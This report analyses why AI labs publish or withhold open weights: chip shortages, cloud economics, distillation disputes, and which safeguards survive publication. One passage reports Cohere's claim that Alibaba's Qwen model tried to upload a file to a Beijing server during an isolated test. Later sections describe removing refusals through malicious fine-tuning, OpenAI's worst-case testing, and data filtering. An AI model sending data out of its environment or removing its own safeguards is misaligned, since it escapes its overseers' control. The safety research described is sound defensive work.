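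Moonshot could have got help from outside hosts by giving the weights privately to a few of them, as American labs do when they sell closed models through a partner's cloud. Publishing the weights normally saves a lab from negotiating with each host, but K3's licence requires large hosts to negotiate anyway. The chip shortage is therefore a better explanation for Moonshot wanting outside hosts than for its letting everyone download the model.

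Chan thinks limited computing power makes openness more attractive to Chinese labs, but as Krywko notes, chip restrictions do not fully explain their openness. Alibaba faced the same restrictions and kept nearly all its Max models closed, while Meta, which does not face them, has published very large models.

### Foreign buyers' distrust of Chinese servers

A foreign company that uses a Chinese lab's own service sends its data to that lab, and Luong lists this among the security concerns about Chinese models. Open weights let customers avoid this by using a model through another host. A Microsoft customer, for example, can use K3 through Fireworks without sending any data to Moonshot.

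Foreign distrust may explain some of the demand for Chinese open-weight models, but it is harder to show that distrust motivated the labs to release them. Moonshot's announcement does not mention it. Sales through American hosts don't establish this motive either, since Moonshot would want access to those hosts' chips even if every foreign customer trusted it.

Running a model on trusted servers removes only some of the reasons to distrust it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine. A file of weights can't send data anywhere by itself, but companies increasingly connect models to software that lets the models run commands and use the internet. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in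 Beijing during an isolated test, Stan reports. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in publicising such a result.

American companies may also be reluctant to say that they use Chinese models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) searched US patents and patent applications for the names of language models. Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appeared often, while Qwen and DeepSeek were almost absent, even though researchers at American companies regularly mentioned the Chinese models in papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal review and political sensitivities keep the Chinese models' names out of patents.

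### Gaining users by giving models away

As Helen Toner argued, a lab behind the frontier can use an open release to show how advanced it is. Luong writes that popular open models have helped new Chinese labs recruit staff, raise money and find customers. Her main example is MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and saw its shares double on the first day. She takes this as a sign that investors believe in China's open models, but investors may also have been attracted by MiniMax's video generator or by AI companies in general.

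Chinese labs also give up less income than American labs when they publish their weights. Luong notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, and that the state subsidises their use of AI models to encourage adoption.

Alibaba's leaders have described openness as a way to increase use of its models. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of its cloud business, said that Alibaba had opened Qwen models of every size and type, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that this brings in money because developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines will also need cloud computing for their finished products, and Alibaba can rent them the servers, according to the newsletter article *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026).

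Ye's description was too generous, because Alibaba did not release a Max model openly until August 2026. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* called that decision a change of business strategy. Until then, Alibaba had given away models good enough to attract developers and charged for the best one. Wu's argument supports that arrangement, since a developer can start with a small free model and move to a larger paid one.

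Moonshot had more demand for K3 than it could serve in July, yet it also released the weights of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, that autumn. If labs published weights only to get noticed, we would expect them to stop once they had enough customers. Moonshot may have thought it still had too few users compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, or it may have been short of chips again.

### Exchange among labs

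Open weights let labs build on each other's work. DeepSeek based some of its small R1 models on Qwen, for example, and ByteDance built a popular video-captioning model on another Qwen model. Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, two Chinese scholars cited by Luong, argue that this lets labs try more technical approaches and share the cost of development.

This is good for Chinese AI as a whole, but a single lab could benefit from its rivals' open models while keeping its own closed. A lab needs another reason to release its model, such as a better reputation among researchers or the hope that outsiders will improve it.

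Outside developers improve open models, especially small ones. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official releases from American and Chinese labs with 1,792 versions that other developers had fine-tuned or otherwise altered. In every size class, the best altered versions repeatedly matched or beat the official models on standard tests, and the improvement was largest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some of the improvement is probably due to luck or training for the tests, since the comparison uses the best of many attempts. Still, the results suggest a lab can get most of the benefit of outside help by publishing small models, as Alibaba continues to do.

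Labs can also share methods without sharing their best model's weights. Moonshot published a technical report and some of its training software alongside K3. Part of that software lets K3 process input text 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Other labs could have used both the report and the software even if Moonshot had kept K3 closed.

### State support and the "Two Loops" argument

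In *Two Loops*, Luong argues that China "has opted to go all in" on open AI and that two cycles strengthen this approach over time. In the first, labs publish models, developers adopt and improve them, and labs use the improvements in their next models. In the second, factories and robotics companies adapt small open models, and using them in real work produces data that can improve later models. Chinese governments help by subsidising AI use, cutting electricity bills for data centres and funding open-source projects.

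Her evidence includes a count by Epoch AI, in which the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and the number of American ones from 213 to 622. Chinese open models have outnumbered Chinese closed ones since 2023. She notes that this growth coincided with state support, and that such counts vary greatly with the method. The Chinese government claimed 1,509 open models in July 2025.

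The growth also coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT and Llama, so we can't tell from the count how much the state contributed. Cheap electricity and subsidies for using models through an API help closed models as much as open ones. Luong doesn't settle whether Chinese labs prefer openness or adopted it because they had no better option.

The claim that China went "all in" also needs qualifying. Alibaba was keeping its best model closed when Luong's paper came out in March 2026. It also kept Qwen4-Max closed four months after Xi Jinping publicly called for more open-source AI, so a large company can evidently keep its best model closed despite state encouragement to open it.

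The second loop is a weaker explanation for releasing flagships, because it depends on small models. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that used AI and camera data to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. The example doesn't show that the factory's data reached the lab that made the model. If a factory runs an open model on its own machines, the lab receives no data unless the factory shares it, whereas every request to a closed model goes to its developer. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered", which suggests that such sharing was not yet common.

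### Did American restrictions make China more open?

Jin and colleagues looked for a link between American policy and Chinese interest in open models. They counted how often people on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, copied projects into their own accounts (known as forking). They compared the five weeks before and after each of four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and new export controls in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

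After these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project among users the researchers classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference was greatest around the export controls. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other projects to account for changes across GitHub.

However, they had to guess where users were from the time of day. They counted forks made before 18:00 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" hours include the European working day and the morning in New York. They also cover 18 hours of the day, compared with six for the American group, so a worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would look three times as large in China as in America. The reported rise is twelve times as large, so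 the longer period doesn't explain all of the difference, but some of the "Chinese" forks probably came from elsewhere.

Other events may also have affected the results. DeepSeek's release of V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's export controls, gave programmers another reason to fork AI projects.

Chinese forks, however well measured, are evidence about the programmers who use open models rather than the labs that release them. Chinese programmers also copied American projects. The study reports its findings as associations and notes that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls tightened. American restrictions may have made open models more attractive in China, but they did not start the Chinese government's support for them.

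### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

In the spring of 2026 Alibaba launched three closed models in three days. According to Jordamøn, the company said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers.

Competition with Moonshot probably contributed to Alibaba's decision to open Qwen3.8-Max that August. The Decoder noted that Alibaba was already promoting Qwen3.8, with a promise of open weights, when Moonshot ran short of capacity in July. Developers who could not subscribe to K3 were likely to be interested in another large Chinese model. However, Alibaba did not give competition as its reason.

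Alibaba also gave no reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed in November. According to TecAdmin, its press release said only that smaller open-weight models would follow soon. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

Alibaba's most likely reason for withholding the weights is income from cloud services, because this fits what the company said in the spring. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and has promised to spend $53 billion on AI infrastructure over three years. If Alibaba publishes a model's weights, another host can sell access without having paid to train the model. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, half or less of what Moonshot charges for K3. Withholding the weights lets it offer a low price without worrying that another host will undercut it with the same model.

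But Alibaba had the same revenue target in August, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a licence that restricted large hosts. Tencent also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, and it still published the weights of Hy4 that autumn. A cloud business gives a company a reason to keep its best model closed, but other reasons can outweigh it.

Alibaba may also need outside hosts less than Moonshot does. Wu plans to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times, and Alibaba designs its own AI chips. These projects are expensive, which gives Alibaba another reason to charge for its best model.

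Or Alibaba may no longer have felt it had to catch up. It said Qwen4-Max beat Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at coding, but its own results were mixed. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, to K3.1 Pro's 75.5. On a test of command-line work, it scored 48.5, far below the 67.2 that Stan gives for Kimi K3.1. Developers who wanted the best Chinese model for programming still had good reason to choose Moonshot's.

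Stock-market pressure is harder to connect to the decision. Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head had recently applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, and investors may prefer a company that charges for its best products. But T-Head is a chipmaker, and Alibaba's own shares have traded publicly for years. MiniMax promised to release M4's weights eleven months after its own listing.

Alibaba emphasized security at the launch but did not give it as a reason for withholding the weights. It said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's hacking skills and strengthened its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its internal tests found no evidence that the model would greatly help users carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. If those tests are right, Alibaba had less reason to fear releasing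 the weights. Moonshot and Tencent also limited the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro and Hy4, and both published the weights.

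## Why do American labs release some models and keep their best ones closed?

A company that earns its money from chips, cloud computing or advertising can gain when AI models are cheap, even if it gives its own away. But if a company sells access to its best model, it loses income once customers can get that model elsewhere. Several American labs do both kinds of business, which helps explain why they publish small or older models and charge for their best ones. Labs also worry about misuse and about competitors training on their models' outputs.

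### Who gains when models are cheap

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Models run on chips, so cheaper models increase demand for chips and for the data centres that rent them out.

Nvidia has the clearest incentive to release models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. RedMonk thinks Nvidia's hardware profits can cover the cost of developing its Nemotron models. Nvidia also gives up little by publishing them, because selling access to models is not its main business.

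Amazon rents out servers and earns money whichever model its customers run on them. Ergo's licence also protects that business, because large competing hosts need Amazon's agreement to sell the model. This may be how Amazon reconciled releasing Ergo with Matt Garman's remark a year earlier that he wouldn't give away something that cost billions to build.

Google and Meta get most of their income from advertising, which can pay for models that make their other products more useful. Google also has a cloud business. But both companies now sell access to models too, so they could lose sales by releasing the weights. Meta published large Llama models when selling access was a minor part of its business, and it now charges for Muse Wonder. This change fits the theory that labs keep models closed to protect sales, though Meta had already kept Muse Spark closed six months before Muse Wonder went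 on sale.

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their own models and have no larger business that would profit if models became cheap. Axios adds that both were preparing to list on the stock market in 2026, so they needed to show investors they could make money.

### What a lab gives up by publishing a model

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab from the first section, sells access to an older model and a flagship. The figures here are also invented. Larkfield used to charge $10 per million tokens for the older model, which costs $2 per million to run. It sells a trillion tokens a month from that model, so its monthly profit on it was $8 million. Then a rival published an equally good open-weight model, and hosting providers began selling access to it for $3 per million tokens. Larkfield had to match that price, which cut its monthly profit on the older model to $1 million.

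| | Older model | Flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $3 | $25 |
| Cost of running the model, per million tokens | $2 | $5 |
| Tokens sold per month | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Monthly profit | $1 million | $40 million |

If Larkfield publishes the older model, it can lose at most $1 million a month. Some flagship customers might switch to the free model, but they could already have switched to the rival's. In return, developers become familiar with Larkfield's models, and some may later pay for the flagship.

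No rival gives away a model as good as the flagship. If Larkfield published it, hosts could sell access for perhaps $6 per million tokens. Even if Larkfield matched that price and kept every customer, its profit would fall from $40 million to $2 million a month. If a rival needed four months to publish an equal model, releasing the flagship on launch day would cost Larkfield $152 million. After those four months, a rival would be giving away an equal model, as with Larkfield's older model, and Larkfield could publish the flagship at little cost.

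A cloud business could make up for the lost income only if it were very large. Suppose Larkfield also rented out servers and made $1 for every million tokens that other companies processed on them. It would need 38 trillion extra tokens a month to replace that income, 19 times what it sells now through its flagship. This may be why Google keeps Gemini closed although it has a cloud business.

xAI's practice of publishing older Grok models after replacing them fits this reasoning well. OpenAI's gpt-oss fits too, since it was new but performed like a closed model OpenAI already sold, and strong Chinese open models were already available. However, the labs don't publish what each model earns. The example also assumes that customers treat the rival's model as a true equal. If many of them avoid Chinese models, an American lab's older model will keep more of its income, and publishing it will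 cost more.

### What bond and share prices suggest

Björkegren's study of bond markets offers some evidence on whether investors expect open and closed models to have different economic effects. He chose bonds because, in theory, people who expect enormous wealth or a catastrophe have less reason to save, which should push up long-term interest rates. His sample has 23 open releases and 24 closed ones. The periods he measured around these releases often overlap, so he also used a regression to separate the effect of each release from the effects of the others and from the general trend.

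As described earlier, government bond yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Corporate bond yields followed the same pattern. Neither the models' test scores nor their distance from the frontier explained the difference. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people or spread differently through the economy than the gains from closed ones.

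The theory of complements suggests that shares in companies that sell models should do worse when a competitor gives one away. Björkegren found hints that shares in US technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases, but he considers the results too noisy to conclude much from them. These companies may sell models, chips or both, so even a clear result would be hard to interpret.

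### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, days after White House officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter defending open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral among the signatories. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X.

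The letter asks the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft, and to address unlawful copying of closed models with narrowly targeted measures. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as attackers' and that letting many people examine a model makes it safer.

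Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic is on neither list.

OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described both labs as wary of open models. But the letter placed no obligations on the companies that signed it, so OpenAI and Google could support everyone's freedom to publish weights while keeping their own best models closed, as both have done since.

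Many of the other signatories sell chips or servers, or build products on other companies' models, so they benefit directly from open weights. On 27 July Nvidia also founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for security work and includes Thinking Machines as a member. Nvidia wrote at the launch that the world "needs both closed and open models", both of which run on its chips.

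### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of wanting open-weight models banned to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

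Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a model is open, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army. His other main fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may pose more of this risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily apply safeguards to them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American companies from using open-weight models wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

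He instead proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

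Amodei's opposition to a ban that would have removed some competitors counts against the charge that he only wants protection from them. So does Anthropic's decision not to offer Mythos to the general public, which RedMonk attributes to fears that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws. But chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

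Amodei's safety argument explains why Anthropic keeps its strongest models closed, but not why it has never published a small or old one, which he says could be a public good. The likely loss of income doesn't explain this either, since rivals already give away models as good as Anthropic's older ones. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic has little to gain, because it doesn't sell chips, cloud services or advertising and already has plenty of paying customers.

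### Why published weights make distillation easier

According to RedMonk, some American labs are increasingly reluctant to publish weights because they fear distillation. Competitors can already distil a closed model by collecting its answers, but published weights would give them more information and remove most of the obstacles.

Suppose a model gives "blue" a 60% chance of following "The sky was", "grey" 25% and "dark" 10%. Someone using the model through a service normally sees only the chosen word, and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate these probabilities. With the weights, they could compute the probability of every possible next word at once. A second model learns more from each example when it is trained to match all those probabilities than when it is trained only on the chosen words.

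A lab that runs a reasoning model as a service can also hide the model's intermediate steps, limit how many requests a customer sends, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. None of this works on a downloaded model, because users can run it as often as their hardware allows without the lab knowing.

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train models on their outputs, but many open-weight licences have no such rule. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that used text generated by Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. The lab could legally do this with Kimi, although it could not have used GPT or Claude in the same way. Sequoia, an investment firm, suggests that American labs sell vetted companies the right to train on their models, perhaps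 after a delay.

### The distillation dispute

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said the labs went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

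| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the lab wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, image analysis |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would partly make up for not seeing the model's own intermediate steps. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

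Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, details of the computer systems they used, and data attached to their requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. But the post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts. They also can't tell from the number of exchanges how much any model improved. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

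None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation that month. Axios reports that critics called distillation a normal part of AI development and said Anthropic was poorly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement makes the complaint awkward, but it is irrelevant to whether the labs used fake accounts.

OpenAI made a similar claim about DeepSeek to a congressional committee in February, according to Just Security. Anthropic later told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the "largest known distillation attack", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned*. Both accusers compete with the Chinese labs, but they are also the only companies that can see the traffic.

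The dispute grew after Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* on 23 July that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence.

China's Commerce Ministry gave a similar answer, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi supports the second claim, although it involved published weights rather than fake accounts. The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones to depend on them. A short interval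 makes it unlikely that a lab based all of a model's training on a new competing model, but fine-tuning on that model's answers could take only weeks.

The best independent evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research. He statistically analysed responses from Moonshot AI's K3 and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It doesn't show how much that text contributed to K3's abilities, or how it got into the data, since people post many conversations with Claude online.

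Anthropic made a more specific accusation in September. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fake accounts to secretly forward almost 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude, and of presenting the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained Kimi on those answers. Answers to real customers' questions are probably more useful for training than answers to invented ones. This accusation, too, rests on Anthropic's own investigation.

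If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, keeping weights private has not stopped competitors from distilling its models, but it has forced them to use resellers, pay for answers and risk losing their accounts. If a lab published the weights of its best model, any competitor could distill it without these obstacles.

### Can open development pay for itself?

Garman objected that open models are expensive to build and often have no reliable source of income. Other companies can also host an open model and charge less than its developer. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models 70–90% cheaper to use than closed models of equal ability. Those prices benefit customers but leave little money for training the next model.

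RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and considers the finances of startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot even less certain than those of the leading closed labs. Among the closed labs, it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic subsidise their customers' use and would have to keep growing while charging enough to make a profit.

Reflection and Arcee AI, two American startups that develop open models, signed the July letter. The letter argues that customers want to control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid depending on a single supplier. These are good reasons to expect demand for open models, but it doesn't explain how a developer would recover its training costs.

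A lab that releases its weights could still charge for related services. Sequoia describes Reflection as building models for businesses and governments, which may pay for installation, customisation and support even when the weights are free. IBM already sells consulting and software alongside its open Granite models. But Granite models are small, so IBM's experience doesn't show that such services could fund a model the size of Kimi K3.

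Startups can also spend less on training by learning from other open models, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi. This saves money only while someone else keeps developing and publishing stronger models. Moonshot and Mistral have instead released their biggest models under licences that require some large companies to negotiate before using them. This may bring in some of the income that would otherwise go to companies that host the models, but it gives up the permissive terms that attract many users to open models.

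## What happens to safety measures once weights are public?

Most of the protections on a closed model come from software and staff around the model, so they don't cover copies that people download and run themselves. Refusal training is part of the weights, but people who download a model can remove its refusals with further training. Before releasing a model, labs can test how dangerous an altered copy could become and try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

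### Which protections survive publication

| Protection | On a closed service | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines dangerous requests | Users can remove it by further training |
| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | They work only if whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring | The developer looks for suspicious use | Only a hosting provider can do this, for its own customers |
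| Account bans | The developer shuts out people who misuse the model | A hosting provider can, but the user can go elsewhere |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Filtered training data | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | It still lacks it until someone adds it |

Hosting providers can restore some of this protection. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns companies that they may need extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own service. But a host has no control over people who run the model on their own machines.

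Refusals are easy to remove. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They add that people have published "uncensored" versions of many other open models. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for ordinary work, and that standard tests may not reveal the change.

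### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

A lab that only checks whether its model refuses dangerous requests learns little about what people could do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues note that Google and Meta had relied on such checks for earlier Gemma and Llama models. For gpt-oss, Wallace's team instead used what they call malicious fine-tuning, training copies of the larger model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

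The researchers assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of gpt-oss for biology, using specialist questions and practice with a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the danger level for it.

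They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models. It answered written questions well but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Accounts of the fourth, which covers practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, conflict:

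- Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points lower than o3.
- Wallace and colleagues write that it scored one point higher.
- OpenAI's model card puts o3 first, though it used a slightly later version of gpt-oss.

Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial summary of the paper, lists scores of 75.7 for gpt-oss and 76.9 for o3. The 1.2 points probably come from these scores, which suggests that the sentence in the paper swaps the two models. This matters little, since the margin of error on some of the tests is several points wide. But the 1.2-point gap makes gpt-oss sound closer to o3 than it was overall. In the same list, o3 leads by 11 points at finding errors in published laboratory procedures.

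SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a web browser.

The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored three points below o3 on professional-level competition challenges, and no model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts against a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

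OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release it.

### How much the test can show

The non-profit METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. In response, for example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, which made the simulated attacker stronger.

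OpenAI did not fully adopt METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating. It said it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how much higher a score would have led OpenAI to withhold it.

Test results also depend on what kind of attacker the lab assumes. METR notes that the test did not cover a biology company that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result, which others could misuse. Zhang argues that before testing, labs should describe the attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Otherwise two labs could both call a model safe while assuming quite different attackers.

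Even a thorough test can miss dangers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

The results are also out of date as a guide to open models in general. In 2025, every model OpenAI tested failed at the simulated network attacks. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had completed a long attack on a different simulated network in one of ten attempts. The method is still useful, but applying it to a model like K3 might produce much less reassuring results.

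### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, a user who removes its refusals still has to teach it that material, which takes data, computing power and some skill.

Mild filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A model can probably still learn a fact when its training data mentions that fact half as often.

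O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more strictly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A looser version used a small language model to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged in the final stage, which roughly halved the share removed there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

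The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they could not compare possible answers. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, and the filtering remained effective for as many as 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added to a finished model.

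Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also did not restore the filtered knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

These results show that filtering is more durable than other safeguards, but not that it would stop a determined attacker. Each retraining attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which costs a tiny fraction of the million dollars or more that OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend.

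Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a web search might, the models answered questions well. The researchers argue that a person who can find such a passage could simply read it. This is reasonable for a single fact, but a model might still help someone who can find the scientific literature yet doesn't understand it. Adding circuit breaking made filtered models less able to use such passages. No combination of safeguards the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

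The experiments tested models much smaller than Kimi K3 on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the original set of questions, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess, but the test still can't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

### Later research on filtering

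Filtering out whole documents is crude, since a mostly harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore examines filtering individual tokens, which could keep more useful text.

Filtering also works on models that process proteins instead of language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained without viral proteins. They did worse on viral proteins and no worse on others, and the effect was stronger and harder to undo in larger models. This is encouraging because developers usually publish the weights of specialised biology models, but the paper still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

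Besides filtering a subject out of the training text, a lab can push the model away from that subject during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this combination using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, the protected one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as a model protected by filtering alone. It is unknown whether this would hold for a model a thousand times larger.

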